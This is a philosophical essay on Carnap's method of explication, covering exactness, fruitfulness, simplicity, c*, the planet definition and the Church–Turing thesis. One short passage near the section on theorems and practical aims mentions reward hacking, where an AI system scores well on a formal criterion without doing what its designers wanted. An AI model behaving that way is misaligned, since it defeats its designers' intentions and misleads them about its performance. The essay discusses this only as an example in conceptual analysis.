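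The purpose must also have some connection with the old concept. Otherwise one could replace "poor" with "made of copper" and explain that the purpose was to classify metals. Carnap's phrase "the same purpose", read loosely, rules this out. The everyday concept of fish worked well for cooks and fishermen but badly for studying animals, and Carnap's zoologists replaced it for that second purpose. It seems enough that people had been trying to use the old concept for the purpose the new one serves. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, lists similarity among the criteria that define an explication, separately from those that make one good. This fits the copper example, which changes the topic rather than explicating "poor" badly.

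We cannot use Carnap's "most cases" requirement to choose between two rival explicata until someone has specified the relevant cases and the purpose. Under this requirement, an explicator must still justify reversing the verdict on any clear case that matters for her purpose. Tarski and the mathematicians who defined ordered pairs could state their conditions before they looked for a definition, but most explicators cannot, as Carnap could not with "confirmation".

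## Exactness and simplicity

Carnap required an explicatum to have exact rules of use within a connected system of concepts, but he did not define "exact". In 1950 he often wrote as if concepts were either exact or inexact, but in 1963 he emphasized that the explicatum need only be more precise than the explicandum. He also emphasized that how far to move from ordinary language is a matter of degree.

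Because exactness comes in degrees, people can explicate an explicatum again. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace such a series in ancient logic, starting with debates in Plato's Academy, where speakers used all sorts of arguments, including analogies and examples. Aristotle turned these debates into a regulated game of questions and answers, and then defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what the speaker has laid down. This definition excludes analogies, which can lead from truths to a falsehood. His formal system in the *Prior Analytics* is stricter still, covering only two-premise arguments whose sentences each take one of four forms, such as "All A is B" and "Some A is not B". Modern logicians have made the system more exact by restating it in their own notation. Aristotle's definition and system both increased exactness, but each excluded arguments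 that people had used.

The surrounding system matters because a definition is only as exact as the words in it. Zoologists define piscis partly by "cold-blooded", but tuna keep their swimming muscles warmer than the water around them, so it is unclear whether they count as cold-blooded. Zoologists can leave the question open if nothing they want to establish depends on it. In *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, De Benedetto (2023) accordingly interprets exactness as relative to a task.

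Brun finds several demands in Carnap's remarks on exactness. The rules for the explicatum must be explicit, unambiguous and consistent. Österblom explains that these conditions do not allow trade-offs, so an explicator cannot excuse a contradiction by pointing to the laws she has gained. Vagueness, by contrast, is a matter of degree, and so is how finely a concept lets people distinguish things, such as temperatures whose difference is too small to feel.

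### Naess's account of precision

Carnap sympathized with a definition of "more precise than" by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it roughly as follows:

An expression U is more precise than an expression T if and only if U's admissible interpretations form a non-empty proper subset of T's.

This means that there is at least one admissible way of understanding U, and that T can admissibly be understood in all the same ways and at least one more.

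The sentence "The meeting is at nine on Friday" has four admissible interpretations if readers cannot tell whether it means this Friday or next Friday, or morning or evening. "The meeting is at nine this Friday" and "The meeting is at nine in the morning on Friday" each allow only two of them, so both are more precise than the original. Neither is more precise than the other, because each allows an interpretation that the other excludes. Naess's definition therefore does not rank all expressions on one scale. It also requires a more precise expression to have at least one admissible interpretation. Otherwise "at nine in the morning on Friday evening", which has none, would count as more precise than "at nine on Friday".

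Österblom uses the philosopher Peter Ludlow's terms "narrowing" for restricting what a word applies to and "sharpening" for reducing its vagueness. A sharper word has fewer admissible interpretations, but it does not necessarily apply to fewer things. Narrowing a word also does not necessarily sharpen it. "Bald Norwegian" applies to fewer people than "bald" does, but it is no clearer how much hair a bald Norwegian may have.

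Naess's definition works for explications that only settle open cases, but not for piscis. Whales were clear cases of the old concept "fish", so no admissible interpretation of the word excluded them. Piscis is therefore not more precise than "fish" in Naess's sense, although Carnap called greater precision the "only essential requirement" in 1963. Brun rejects that requirement for a different reason. He argues that piscis would still be the better explicatum if it were exactly as vague as the old concept, because zoologists can make more generalizations with it. He therefore requires only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum.

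Österblom questions Carnap's claim that zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales. If a fish is any animal that lives in the sea, it is unclear whether animals that spend only part of their time there are fish. Zoologists could have stipulated that a fish spends more than half its life in the sea, but they would have had little reason to choose that limit over another.

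### Why a formal language is neither required nor enough

Carnap stated in 1963 that an explicatum need not belong to a formal language, though many commentators have assumed that it must. He allowed that the explicatum might belong to ordinary language, "although perhaps to a more exact part of it", and gave everyday number words as an example of an elementary system. He considered symbolic logic the most efficient method, but recommended it for philosophical explications only in special cases.

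A formal language does not guarantee exactness either. Frege wrote his theory of numbers in a fully formal language, and in 1902 Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. Consistent formal theories can also leave open what they are about. First-order Peano arithmetic is a standard formal theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. As Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out, Carnap noted that its axioms are also true of other structures. Some of these contain all the ordinary numbers followed by objects that can't be reached by counting up from 0. In Naess's terms, the axioms have many admissible interpretations. Carnap likewise held that a "genuine explication" of probability needs an interpretation as well as axioms.

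Hempel pointed out that a definition must also make clear the logical form of the sentences in which the term occurs. "Husband" can stand for a relation, as in "x is a husband of y", or for a property, as in "x is a husband". Older textbooks defined "the probability of an event" as if it depended on the event alone. But the probability that a certain man will die this year may differ depending on whether he is considered as a sixty-year-old or as a smoker, so the same event seemed to have two probabilities. Defining probability relative to a reference class or a body of information removes the paradox. Hempel considered "vital force" unsuitable for even a moderately precise hypothesis, because people who used the term had not specified whether it stood for a property or a magnitude, or whether it applied to organisms or to biological processes. An explicator can settle such questions in plain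 English, and replacing "vital force" with the symbol *V* would not settle them.

### Measurable and computable concepts

An exact concept need not be quantitative. Carnap distinguished classificatory concepts such as "warm", comparative ones such as "warmer" and quantitative ones such as temperature. He observed that scientists who cannot find a way to measure something, especially in psychology and the social sciences, sometimes think they have to settle for classification. They overlook comparative concepts, which can also be exact.

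Carnap preferred comparative concepts that mean "at least as much" to those that mean "more", because we can settle more questions with them. Suppose we have a rule for when one scholar is at least as accomplished as another. Two scholars are then equally accomplished if each is at least as accomplished as the other, and x is more accomplished than y if x is at least as accomplished as y but not vice versa. If we have a rule only for "more accomplished", we cannot define "equally accomplished" in this way, because when neither a physicist nor a historian is more accomplished than the other, they may be equal or there may be no way to compare them.

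A precise measurement does not guarantee a useful concept. Carnap recalled that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing tests exactly, then discarded it because they found no laws connecting it with other quantities. Precise measurement also does not settle what an informal word means. Researchers might score anxiety precisely on a questionnaire and still disagree about what anxiety is.

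A concept can also be exact even if no procedure can determine in every case whether it applies. The mathematical definition of halting has no borderline cases, because a program either halts on a given input or runs forever. But it follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work that no single procedure can determine which happens for every program and input. A well-known mathematical definition of intelligence is likewise exact but uncomputable.

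### The definition of a planet

An explicit definition can have borderline cases. The one that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006 defines a planet as a celestial body that:

- (a) is in orbit around the Sun;
- (b) has enough mass for its own gravity to overcome the rigidity of its material and give it a nearly round shape, known as hydrostatic equilibrium; and
- (c) has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

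Clause (a) is sharp for nearly every body astronomers are likely to ask about. It excludes bodies that orbit other stars, although astronomers call many of those planets too. Clause (b) is less sharp. Hydrostatic equilibrium is an exact idea in physics (roughly, the shape a fluid body of the same mass and rotation would take). But no solid body has exactly that shape (Earth has mountains), and the definition doesn't specify how far a "nearly round" body may depart from it.

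Clause (c) is the least exact, because it does not specify how large the neighbourhood is or how empty it must be. Taken literally, it would exclude Earth, because thousands of asteroids cross its orbit, and Jupiter, which shares its orbit with thousands more. It would also exclude Neptune, since Pluto is sometimes closer to the Sun than Neptune. Astronomers therefore take "cleared" to mean, roughly, that the body dominates its region gravitationally.

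We can make "cleared the neighbourhood" more exact by dividing a body's mass by the total mass of the other bodies in its orbital zone, leaving out its moons. The result is in the thousands or higher for each of the eight planets, but below 1 for Pluto. A minimum of 10 and a minimum of 1,000 would therefore yield the same eight planets. So the phrase's vagueness makes no difference for the bodies that astronomers had to classify in 2006. It could matter if they discovered a large body beyond Neptune with a ratio of, say, 50.

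### Two kinds of simplicity

Carnap proposed measuring a concept's simplicity by the form of its definition and by the form of the laws that connect it with other concepts. A longer definition sometimes leads to simpler laws, as with prime numbers. If mathematicians defined a prime as a positive whole number with no positive divisors except 1 and itself, 1 would be a prime. The usual definition is slightly longer because it also requires a prime to be greater than 1.

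The extra condition simplifies a basic theorem of arithmetic, that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. (A prime counts as a product of one factor.) The only such product for 6 is 2 × 3. If 1 were a prime, 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 would also count, and the theorem would be false unless mathematicians added an exception for factors of 1. Other theorems would need similar exceptions. Carnap gave no rule for weighing the two kinds of simplicity against each other, but the choice is easy here, because stating a condition once in the definition is more convenient than repeating it in many theorems.

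The two definitions of "prime" are equally exact, differ only on whether 1 is prime, and let mathematicians express the same facts. Carnap thought that simplicity should generally decide only in cases like this, where the candidates "achieve about the same". His reason was that scientists had introduced many complicated concepts that turned out to be very useful.

Carnap did not explain why simplicity is good. Österblom thinks it safe to assume that he saw its benefits as purely practical, because simpler definitions and laws are easier to use. That would justify its low rank among his criteria, since scientists can learn to use a complicated concept, but ease of use does not make up for a lack of laws. Brun notes that Goodman gave simplicity a pivotal role in assessing theories. Goodman's view seems more relevant to simple laws than to simple definitions, because laws are part of a theory,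 and their simplicity might be a reason to accept it.

### Whether exactness is a goal in itself

Carnap often described explication simply as making concepts more exact, as though exactness were the goal. Dutilh Novaes and Reck object that it is hard to see why anyone should want exactness for its own sake, particularly since some subjects may be inexact by nature. They suggest that a follower of Carnap should value exactness because it contributes to fruitfulness. Österblom notes that Reck also suggested, in a 2012 article, that Carnap put fruitfulness first. Shepherd and Justus argue that exactness matters because it usually makes a concept more fruitful. Scientists can rarely derive testable predictions from statements whose terms are too vague.

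Österblom agrees that exactness is not a goal in itself, but argues that fruitfulness in Carnap's sense is not one either. Scientists want universal statements to predict and explain things. In his view, both exactness and fruitfulness are means to knowledge, so the objection gives no reason to subordinate one to the other.

Exactness can also reveal hidden disagreements, even if it leads to no new laws. According to Carnap's *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), practically all scientists, if asked, say that "probability" always has the same meaning in science. But when asked what that meaning is, most describe the concept used in mathematical statistics, and a minority describe a different, non-statistical concept. Until they state what they mean, each group can mistake the other's claims for errors about the same subject.

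This benefit is a reason to want exactness before anyone has found a law, but only as a way to understand what others mean. Such understanding requires much less than a formal system, since Carnap's scientists revealed their disagreement by answering a question in ordinary words.

In his 2025 dissertation, Österblom argues that recent writers have given exactness too little weight. Those who put fruitfulness first have concentrated on developed sciences, where researchers already take high standards of exactness for granted. In less developed fields, some researchers are suspicious of exactness, so he thinks explicators there should emphasize it more. Explications in those fields are also often controversial. Following the philosopher A. W. Carus, Österblom thinks this is because choosing one explicatum also determines the language in which later explicata must be stated.

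Österblom also wants to relax Carnap's criterion, because fields that study people as cultural beings may have no well-connected system of concepts for an explicatum to fit into. On his account, an explication must give explicit rules of use, while sharpness and connections with other concepts only make it better. By this standard, the definition of "planet" meets the requirement, and the vagueness of clause (c) only makes it less sharp.

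## Fruitfulness and its conflict with similarity

For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it helps people formulate many universal statements. These are laws of nature for an empirical concept such as piscis, and theorems for a logical or mathematical concept. He also held that a scientific concept is more fruitful the more scientists can connect it with other concepts on the basis of observed facts. Dutilh Novaes and Reck regard fruitfulness as Carnap's real addition to Tarski's requirements, which were only formal correctness and a fit with the informal notion.

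### From "warm" to temperature

Carnap's main example of a fruitful quantitative concept is temperature. He imagined an early, unrecorded stage of language in which people could only call things hot, warm or cold. Later they added "warmer", and finally scientists introduced temperature.

With only "hot" and "cold", one can say little more about the air in a sealed, rigid can than that it presses hard on the walls when hot. With "warmer", one can say that the pressure rises as the air gets warmer. With temperature, one can say that the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature, measured in kelvins from the lowest possible temperature. If the air has a pressure of 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvins, it should reach 110 kilopascals at 330 kelvins. A reading of 130 would mean that the law is wrong or that something has gone wrong with the can, whereas the law about "warmer" is compatible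 with both readings. Temperature also occurs in laws about melting, heat conduction and the speed of chemical reactions.

Carnap required only that, in most cases, the thing that feels warmer also has the higher temperature. Österblom quotes Carnap's example of someone who enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer gives the same reading. People conclude that they were mistaken about the room, not that temperature is a bad explicatum for "warmer". Carnap inferred that "warmer", whose meaning once depended on sensations of heat, had come to mean "having a higher temperature".

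### Which laws count

Carnap's word "many" suggests comparing two concepts by counting the laws in which they occur, but this doesn't work because any law has endless trivial variants. If the pressure of air in a rigid can is proportional to its absolute temperature, the same is true in Oslo, on Tuesdays and in green cans. Theorems also have endless trivial variants, because if *p* is a theorem, so is "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. If two concepts each occur in at least one law, they therefore both occur in infinitely many.

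An explicit definition also doesn't let people state a law that they couldn't state before. Zoologists could replace "piscis" in any law with "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate that has gills throughout life" and have the same law. Using "piscis" makes the law shorter and easier to think of and to combine with others. Fruitfulness is therefore hard to separate from the simplicity of laws, which Carnap discussed under a different criterion. Dutilh Novaes and Reck allow for this by interpreting Carnap as wanting results that people could not have reached with the old concept alone, or could have reached only with much more difficulty.

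Carnap's remark about connections rules out the trivial variants, since a gas law restricted to Tuesdays connects temperature with nothing new, but it doesn't help us decide how valuable each connection is. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that a concept is fruitful in science to the extent that it helps answer significant questions. He also pointed out that biologists and earth scientists often have no universal laws of the kind Carnap wanted. Österblom similarly objects that generalizations with exceptions are useful for prediction and explanation, and that scientists have aims other than finding laws.

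The planet case fits these broader standards better than Carnap's own. Astronomers considered a draft definition that was roughly the adopted one without the clause about clearing the neighbourhood. It would have made both Pluto and the newly discovered Eris planets. The draft was about as exact as the adopted definition, and neither led at once to new laws. But the extra clause reflects how the solar system formed. As dust and gas collected around the young Sun, a few bodies dominated their regions and absorbed or scattered what was left, while Pluto and Eris never did. Astronomers who want their classification to reflect this history have a reason to prefer the narrower concept, although this depends on a judgement about what matters in astronomy. Carnap's criterion needs such a judgement too, because counting laws is not enough to rank concepts.

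### Judging a concept before its laws are known

Explicators choose a concept first and find its laws afterwards, if they find any. Carnap observed that some exactly measured quantities in psychology never led to laws. Other concepts take a long time to prove useful. Greek mathematicians proved many theorems about the ellipse, but it was of little use in astronomy until about eighteen centuries later, when Johannes Kepler used it in 1609 to describe the orbit of Mars.

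Carnap wrote only that piscis "promised to be much more fruitful" than a concept closer to the old one. Zoologists had some evidence for this. They already knew that the animals in piscis shared many properties, so they could reasonably expect them to share others that nobody had yet examined.

Choosing a concept because it looks likely to be fruitful has to be provisional. In 1952 Carnap compared a method of inductive reasoning to a saw or a car, which its owner will replace if he is dissatisfied with it and finds one he prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he later preferred to choose such methods on more principled grounds and gave less weight to how well they had worked. The earlier attitude seems sufficient for concepts in the sciences, where the explicator can adopt the most promising candidate and give it up if it does not lead to the expected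 laws. Even in retrospect, she has to distinguish a concept's contribution from luck, since a bad concept may happen to prompt somebody to look at a problem in a new way.

### Testing Carnap's measure of confirmation

Carnap's own explication of degree of confirmation is a good test of his criteria, because we can calculate exactly what it implies. In the appendix to *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he defined a measure called *c\**. Suppose there are only four ravens and we are interested only in whether each is black. A *state-description* specifies this for every raven, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A *structure-description* specifies only how many ravens are black, so there are five. Carnap gave every structure-description the same initial probability and divided it equally among the state-descriptions that fit it.

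| Black ravens | State-descriptions | Probability of the structure | Probability of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Before any observation, the probability that the third raven is black is 1/2. The probability that the first two are black is 1/5 + 2/20 + 1/30 = 1/3, and the probability that the first three are black is 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. After we see two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is therefore (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. In general, after *s* black ravens and no others, the probability that the next one is black is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2).

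A rival measure gives each of the 16 state-descriptions the same probability, 1/16. It is equally exact and arguably simpler, but on this measure the probability that the next raven is black stays at 1/2 however many black ravens we have seen. We could therefore learn nothing about unseen ravens from observed ones. But *c\** is fruitful by Carnap's own standard, because he derived theorems from it about reasoning from a population to a sample, from a sample to a population and from one sample to another. He also proved that a greater variety of instances gives stronger confirmation.

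The difficulty concerns laws. With four ravens, "All ravens are black" has an initial probability of 1/5. With *N* ravens there are *N* + 1 structure-descriptions, so the initial probability of the law is 1/(*N* + 1). The probability that the first *s* ravens are all black is 1/(*s* + 1), whatever the size of the population. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the law once we have seen them:

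*P*(all ravens are black | the first *s* are black) = (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

If there are a million ravens and we have seen a thousand, all black, the law that all ravens are black has a probability of only about 0.001. Carnap defined the value for an infinite domain as the limit of this probability as the domain size *N* goes to infinity, which is zero for any finite number of observations. The law's probability is also zero before any observations, so black ravens do not raise it, and they confirm the law in neither the absolute nor the incremental sense. "No ravens are black", which a single black raven refutes, also has a probability of zero.

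Carnap answered that people who call a law well confirmed usually need something weaker. An engineer who relies on a law about steel needs it to hold for the bridge she is building, not for every piece of steel in an infinite universe. He therefore proposed measuring a law's *instance confirmation*, the probability that it holds in the next case. If we have observed a thousand ravens and all were black, the probability that the next one is black is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999.

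But if one of the thousand ravens had been white, the law would be false, and the probability that the next raven is black would still be 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998. Instance confirmation usefully measures how safely one can rely on a law in the next case, but it barely distinguishes a law with no observed exceptions from one that the evidence has refuted.

The zero result conflicts with the criterion of similarity. It is exact, and it doesn't count against fruitfulness as Carnap defined it, because it is a theorem about *c\** and would add to a bare count of theorems. But it departs from the way scientists use "confirm", and this matters to them because the hypotheses they test are often universal laws. A defender could accept the zero and argue that no finite evidence supports a claim about infinitely many things, but would still have to explain why scientists call some laws well confirmed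 and others not. Instance confirmation explains this only in part.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka and others later proposed measures that avoid the result. One way is to give the law itself some initial probability. Suppose we assign 1/10 to "All ravens are black" and distribute the remaining 9/10 as Carnap did. Even in an infinite domain, observing nine black ravens then raises the probability of the law to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. However, somebody has to choose the figure of 1/10, whereas *c\** followed from the simple rule of treating all structure-descriptions alike.

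Carnap did not claim that *c\** was the best possible explicatum, only that it might be better than earlier methods. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, compares Carnap's work on induction to what the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", or looking for a good enough solution when the best one is out of reach. On this interpretation, the zero result is a known fault in *c\**, and whether *c\** is still good enough depends on whether its user wants to assess laws or predict the next case.

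### The paradox of adequate formalization

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict in every formalization, and they call this the paradox of adequate formalization. We can set out their argument in four premises:

1. A formalization must be similar enough to its target to count as a formalization of it and to serve the same or closely related purposes.
2. It must also reveal something about the target that people did not learn from their informal conceptions of it.
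3. It can reveal something new only where it fails to match those informal conceptions.
4. Any such mismatch makes it less similar to what it was supposed to formalize.

We can therefore learn something new from a formalization only if it differs substantially from the informal concept. Zoologists, for example, learned more from Piscis than they would have from a concept closer to the everyday idea of fish.

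The argument comes from the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised in 1942 in an essay on Moore. A correct analysis must give a concept identical to the one being analyzed, but then it seems to convey no information. Carnap knew of the exchange between Langford and Moore, and he could escape the paradox by denying that the two concepts have to be identical. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this only weakens the problem, because he still needed the concepts to be somewhat similar. An anonymous referee suggested that they speak of trade-offs between criteria, but they declined because they thought similarity was too important for that description.

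Dutilh Novaes and Reck's argument relies on two senses of "mismatch". The third premise is plausible only if a mismatch is a difference in what people can find out. Arabic numerals stand for the same numbers as Roman ones, but it is much easier to multiply 47 by 29 than XLVII by XXIX, so the new notation leads to results that people would hardly have reached with the old. Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain in a note that they mean a difference in the capacity to generate knowledge, and not directly a difference in concepts or meanings. But then the fourth premise does not follow, because one concept can have a greater capacity to generate knowledge than another and still apply to the same things and serve the same purpose.

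So there is no general paradox, but fruitfulness and similarity do sometimes conflict. Zoologists had to stop counting whales as fish to get their laws. Physicists gave up less similarity when they defined temperature, because it agrees with felt warmth in most cases.

### Statistical prediction rules

Dutilh Novaes and Reck use statistical prediction rules to show how a formal tool can be fruitful. These rules are simple formulas that researchers fit to past data and then apply mechanically to new cases. Dutilh Novaes and Reck take their figures from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout.

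In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with the predictions of trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' end-of-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and had the student's high-school grades, results from several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the high-school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Dutilh Novaes and Reck report that in later research, rules have beaten expert judgement in about 60 per cent of cases and matched it in the rest.

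Another formula, the Goldberg Rule, classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 55 to 67 per cent for experts. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the later prices of red Bordeaux wines from summer temperature, harvest rain and rainfall the previous winter. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give the accuracy of his formula as more than 90 per cent, though they do not explain what counts as an accurate price forecast. The formula did better than forecasts based on the prices of the young wines, which largely reflect tasters' opinions.

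Part of the explanation is consistency. Radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their own verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" 20 per cent of the time, whereas a formula always gives the same result for the same input. A doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is also more likely to diagnose it in another patient that day, but a formula's result doesn't depend on earlier patients. Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude that exactness can be fruitful because mechanical procedures block habits of thought that mislead people. They add that a badly designed formula will still perform badly.

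They do not claim that these rules are explications, and the comparison is loose in two ways. First, a rule that is right in 70 per cent of cases is not a universal law, so the rules are useful without being fruitful in Carnap's sense. Second, researchers can check a rule against later grades or prices, but no later event shows how strongly a body of evidence supported a theory, so an explicator of "confirmation" cannot build a comparable record of success.

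The rules also give little support to the paradox, because they differ greatly from expert reasoning but still serve the original purpose. They leave out most of what the experts consider relevant, yet Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge that the rules can be used to answer the same questions the experts faced, or similar enough ones.

### When purpose settles the conflict

It therefore seems better to speak of a trade-off with a lower limit on similarity. The explicatum has to be similar enough for the purpose at hand, and the explicator can choose the most fruitful of the candidates that meet this requirement. Carnap's zoologists chose the concept that gave them more laws. Whether *c\** is similar enough depends on its use. The zero result does no harm when the aim is to predict the next few cases, but no number of theorems about samples makes up for it when the aim is to find out how well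 the evidence supports a law.

Purpose cannot settle the conflict between fruitfulness and similarity when people disagree about the purpose, or when one word has to serve two purposes that call for different concepts. Dutilh Novaes and Reck are also right that an explicator must keep some similarity to the original concept. Someone who wants only to understand a concept that people already have can give up very little similarity, however many theorems a replacement would yield.

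### Theorems and practical aims

Fruitfulness for a theory also differs from usefulness for a practical aim. In 1963 Carnap imagined someone saying that it will probably be very hot tomorrow at noon, perhaps to help people plan. He thought a temperature forecast would serve the same purpose more efficiently. This is only partly true, because sweat cools the body less in humid air, so a humid day can be more dangerous for someone working outdoors than a dry day with a higher temperature. Weather services therefore also publish a heat index that combines temperature and humidity. The index appears in hardly any laws of physics, but a foreman deciding whether to send his crew home may find it a better explicatum of "hot" than temperature.

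Brun would not call the heat index an explication, since it serves no theory. The people who wanted the definition can still ask whether it serves their purpose, and they cannot answer that by counting the theorems it yields. The same question arises for the definitions used in theorems about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly by a formal criterion without doing what its designers wanted. A definition may satisfy a mathematician because she can prove a great deal from it, but an engineer who hoped to prevent reward hacking still has to find out whether it covers the cases that worried him.

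## How far a fit can be proved: computability, validity and feasible computation

Some formal definitions match an informal concept so closely that mathematicians treat the match as almost proved. The best-known case is the Church–Turing thesis, which goes back to work Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published separately in 1936. According to the thesis, the effectively computable functions are exactly those a Turing machine can compute. A function from numbers to numbers is effectively computable if a person could work out its value for any input by following a fixed, finite list of rules, without ingenuity and with unlimited time and paper. A Turing machine is an idealized device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions.

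Mathematicians needed an exact concept of computability mainly to prove negative results. They could show that a procedure exists by writing one down, but showing that none exists requires a claim about all possible procedures. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. Church and Turing proved that no such procedure exists, but their proofs are about formal definitions, so they settle Hilbert's question only if those definitions cover every procedure he would have accepted.

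### Grounds for the Church–Turing thesis

Nobody has found a function that people can compute by following rules but that no Turing machine can compute. This is some evidence that Turing computability fits the informal concept, because an earlier candidate, primitive recursion, did have counterexamples. The primitive recursive functions are those one can build from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, by a restricted kind of step-by-step definition. They include addition, multiplication and most functions that people compute in practice. But a person can list the definitions of all the one-input primitive recursive functions as *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and then compute a new function by the rule *d*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1. For every *n*, *d* differs from *fₙ* at the input *n*, so *d* is not on the list. A person can therefore compute *d* by following rules, although it is not primitive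 recursive.

The same argument does not refute the Church–Turing thesis. One can list the Turing machines too, but some run forever on some inputs, so *fₙ*(*n*) may have no value. If the *k*-th machine computes *d*, then *d*(*k*) would have to equal *d*(*k*) + 1 if it had a value, so it follows only that the machine never halts on input *k*.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, uses the proof about *d* to reject the claim that nothing can be proved about an informal concept. The proof shows that some effectively computable function is not primitive recursive. Textbooks rightly call this a theorem, although it uses "effectively computable" without a formal definition.

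The agreement of independent definitions also supports the thesis. Church used rules for rewriting expressions in his notation, the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel used systems of equations from which one can derive a function's values, and functions definable in this way are called recursive. Emil Post used rules for replacing one string of symbols with another. Mathematicians proved that all of these yield the same functions as Turing's machines. This agreement makes it unlikely that any of the definitions is arbitrary, but they could all be too narrow in the same way. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, therefore consider it much weaker support than an argument that starts from the informal concept.

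Church argued that every effectively computable function is recursive. He observed that people compute a function in steps, whether they apply an algorithm or derive the values in a formal logic. If every step is recursive, so is the whole function. But he assumed that every step is recursive. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, follows the logician Wilfried Sieg in calling this the weak point, since anyone who doubted the thesis could doubt the assumption for the same reasons. Gödel also found Church's case deficient, because it didn't connect the formal definition to what people already believed about computing. In 1934 he had suggested that Church start from axioms expressing the generally accepted properties of effective computability and see what followed.

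Turing provided one by asking what a person does when she computes. He imagined her writing symbols in the squares of an exercise book, and argued that a single row of squares would do. She can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, which is why people must check a long numeral bit by bit. She can be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, though she can write herself a note. At each step she can change only what she is looking at and move her attention only a limited distance. What she does next depends only on the symbols in view and her state of mind.

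A Turing machine can imitate a person who works within these limits. Sieg later turned the limits into axioms and proved that the functions computable by anyone who satisfies them are exactly the Turing-computable ones. The remaining doubt is whether the axioms are true of people who compute by rote. No formal proof can settle that, but readers can compare the axioms with their own experience of doing sums. They could not do this with Church's assumption that every step is recursive. Gödel accepted the thesis once he knew Turing's analysis.

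### Whether Turing captured the concept or sharpened it

Smith thinks that before anyone had a theory of computation, the notion of what "can be computed" did not settle whether "can" meant what people can do or what machines can do, under the actual laws of nature or other possible ones, and in a reasonable time or any time at all. Suppose a machine took a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes, so it could determine whether any given program halts by running it. No Turing machine can do this for every program. The early use of "compute" did not clearly rule out counting the accelerating machine as computing, but anyone who counted it would have to reject the thesis.

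Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, called this feature of concepts "open texture". A concept has open texture if its established use seems clear enough for familiar cases but leaves some possible cases undecided. Waismann asked whether we should still call an animal a cat if it looked and behaved like one but then grew to a gigantic size. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro applied the idea to computability, arguing that mathematicians in the 1930s were partly deciding what to count as computing, so the thesis does not simply describe a boundary that already existed.

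De Benedetto reaches a similar view by adding a step to Carnap's method. He argues that between clarifying the explicandum and defining the explicatum, explicators sometimes sharpen the concept semi-formally, which requires choosing which aspects to focus on. Turing focused on the person who computes. In 1953, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov started from the same clarified concept but focused on the process of computation, whoever or whatever carries it out.

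Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich developed Kolmogorov's approach into four axioms in 2008. First, an algorithm proceeds in separate steps. Second, each of its states is a mathematical structure, and how the elements are labelled makes no difference. Third, a fixed, finite list of terms determines every change. Fourth, the starting state contains only basic arithmetic and the input. The first three axioms don't restrict what an algorithm starts with, so without the fourth it could start with a table of answers that no procedure could have produced. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved from the four axioms that algorithms on numbers compute exactly the recursive functions.

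In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, made the concept more precise for machines. Turing's limits don't apply to a device whose parts all change at once, so Gandy justified his own principles on the physical grounds that parts cannot be arbitrarily small and signals cannot travel instantaneously. Devices that satisfy these principles also compute only Turing-computable functions.

These results limit how much open texture matters here. People could have sharpened the notion of computing to admit the accelerating machine, and the thesis would then have failed. But three quite different ways of sharpening it, for people, processes and physical devices, led to the same functions. Hilbert's question had also excluded the accelerating machine, because he wanted a method that mathematicians could follow. De Benedetto calls Turing's work conceptual engineering rather than an analysis of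 an existing concept. De Benedetto seems right about the vague notion of what can be computed, but underrates how much Hilbert's question had already settled.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel offered something closer to a proof for the concept of logical validity. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), his argument comes from a 1967 paper, and later authors, including Hartry Field, George Boolos and John Etchemendy, popularized it.

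The argument is about inferences in a first-order language, which expresses "and", "not", "every", "some" and similar notions. Informally, such an inference is valid in virtue of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things there are and whatever the non-logical words mean. "Every dog is an animal, and some animal is brown, so some dog is brown" is invalid, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false when "dog" means a multiple of 4, "animal" means an even number and "brown" means equal to 2.

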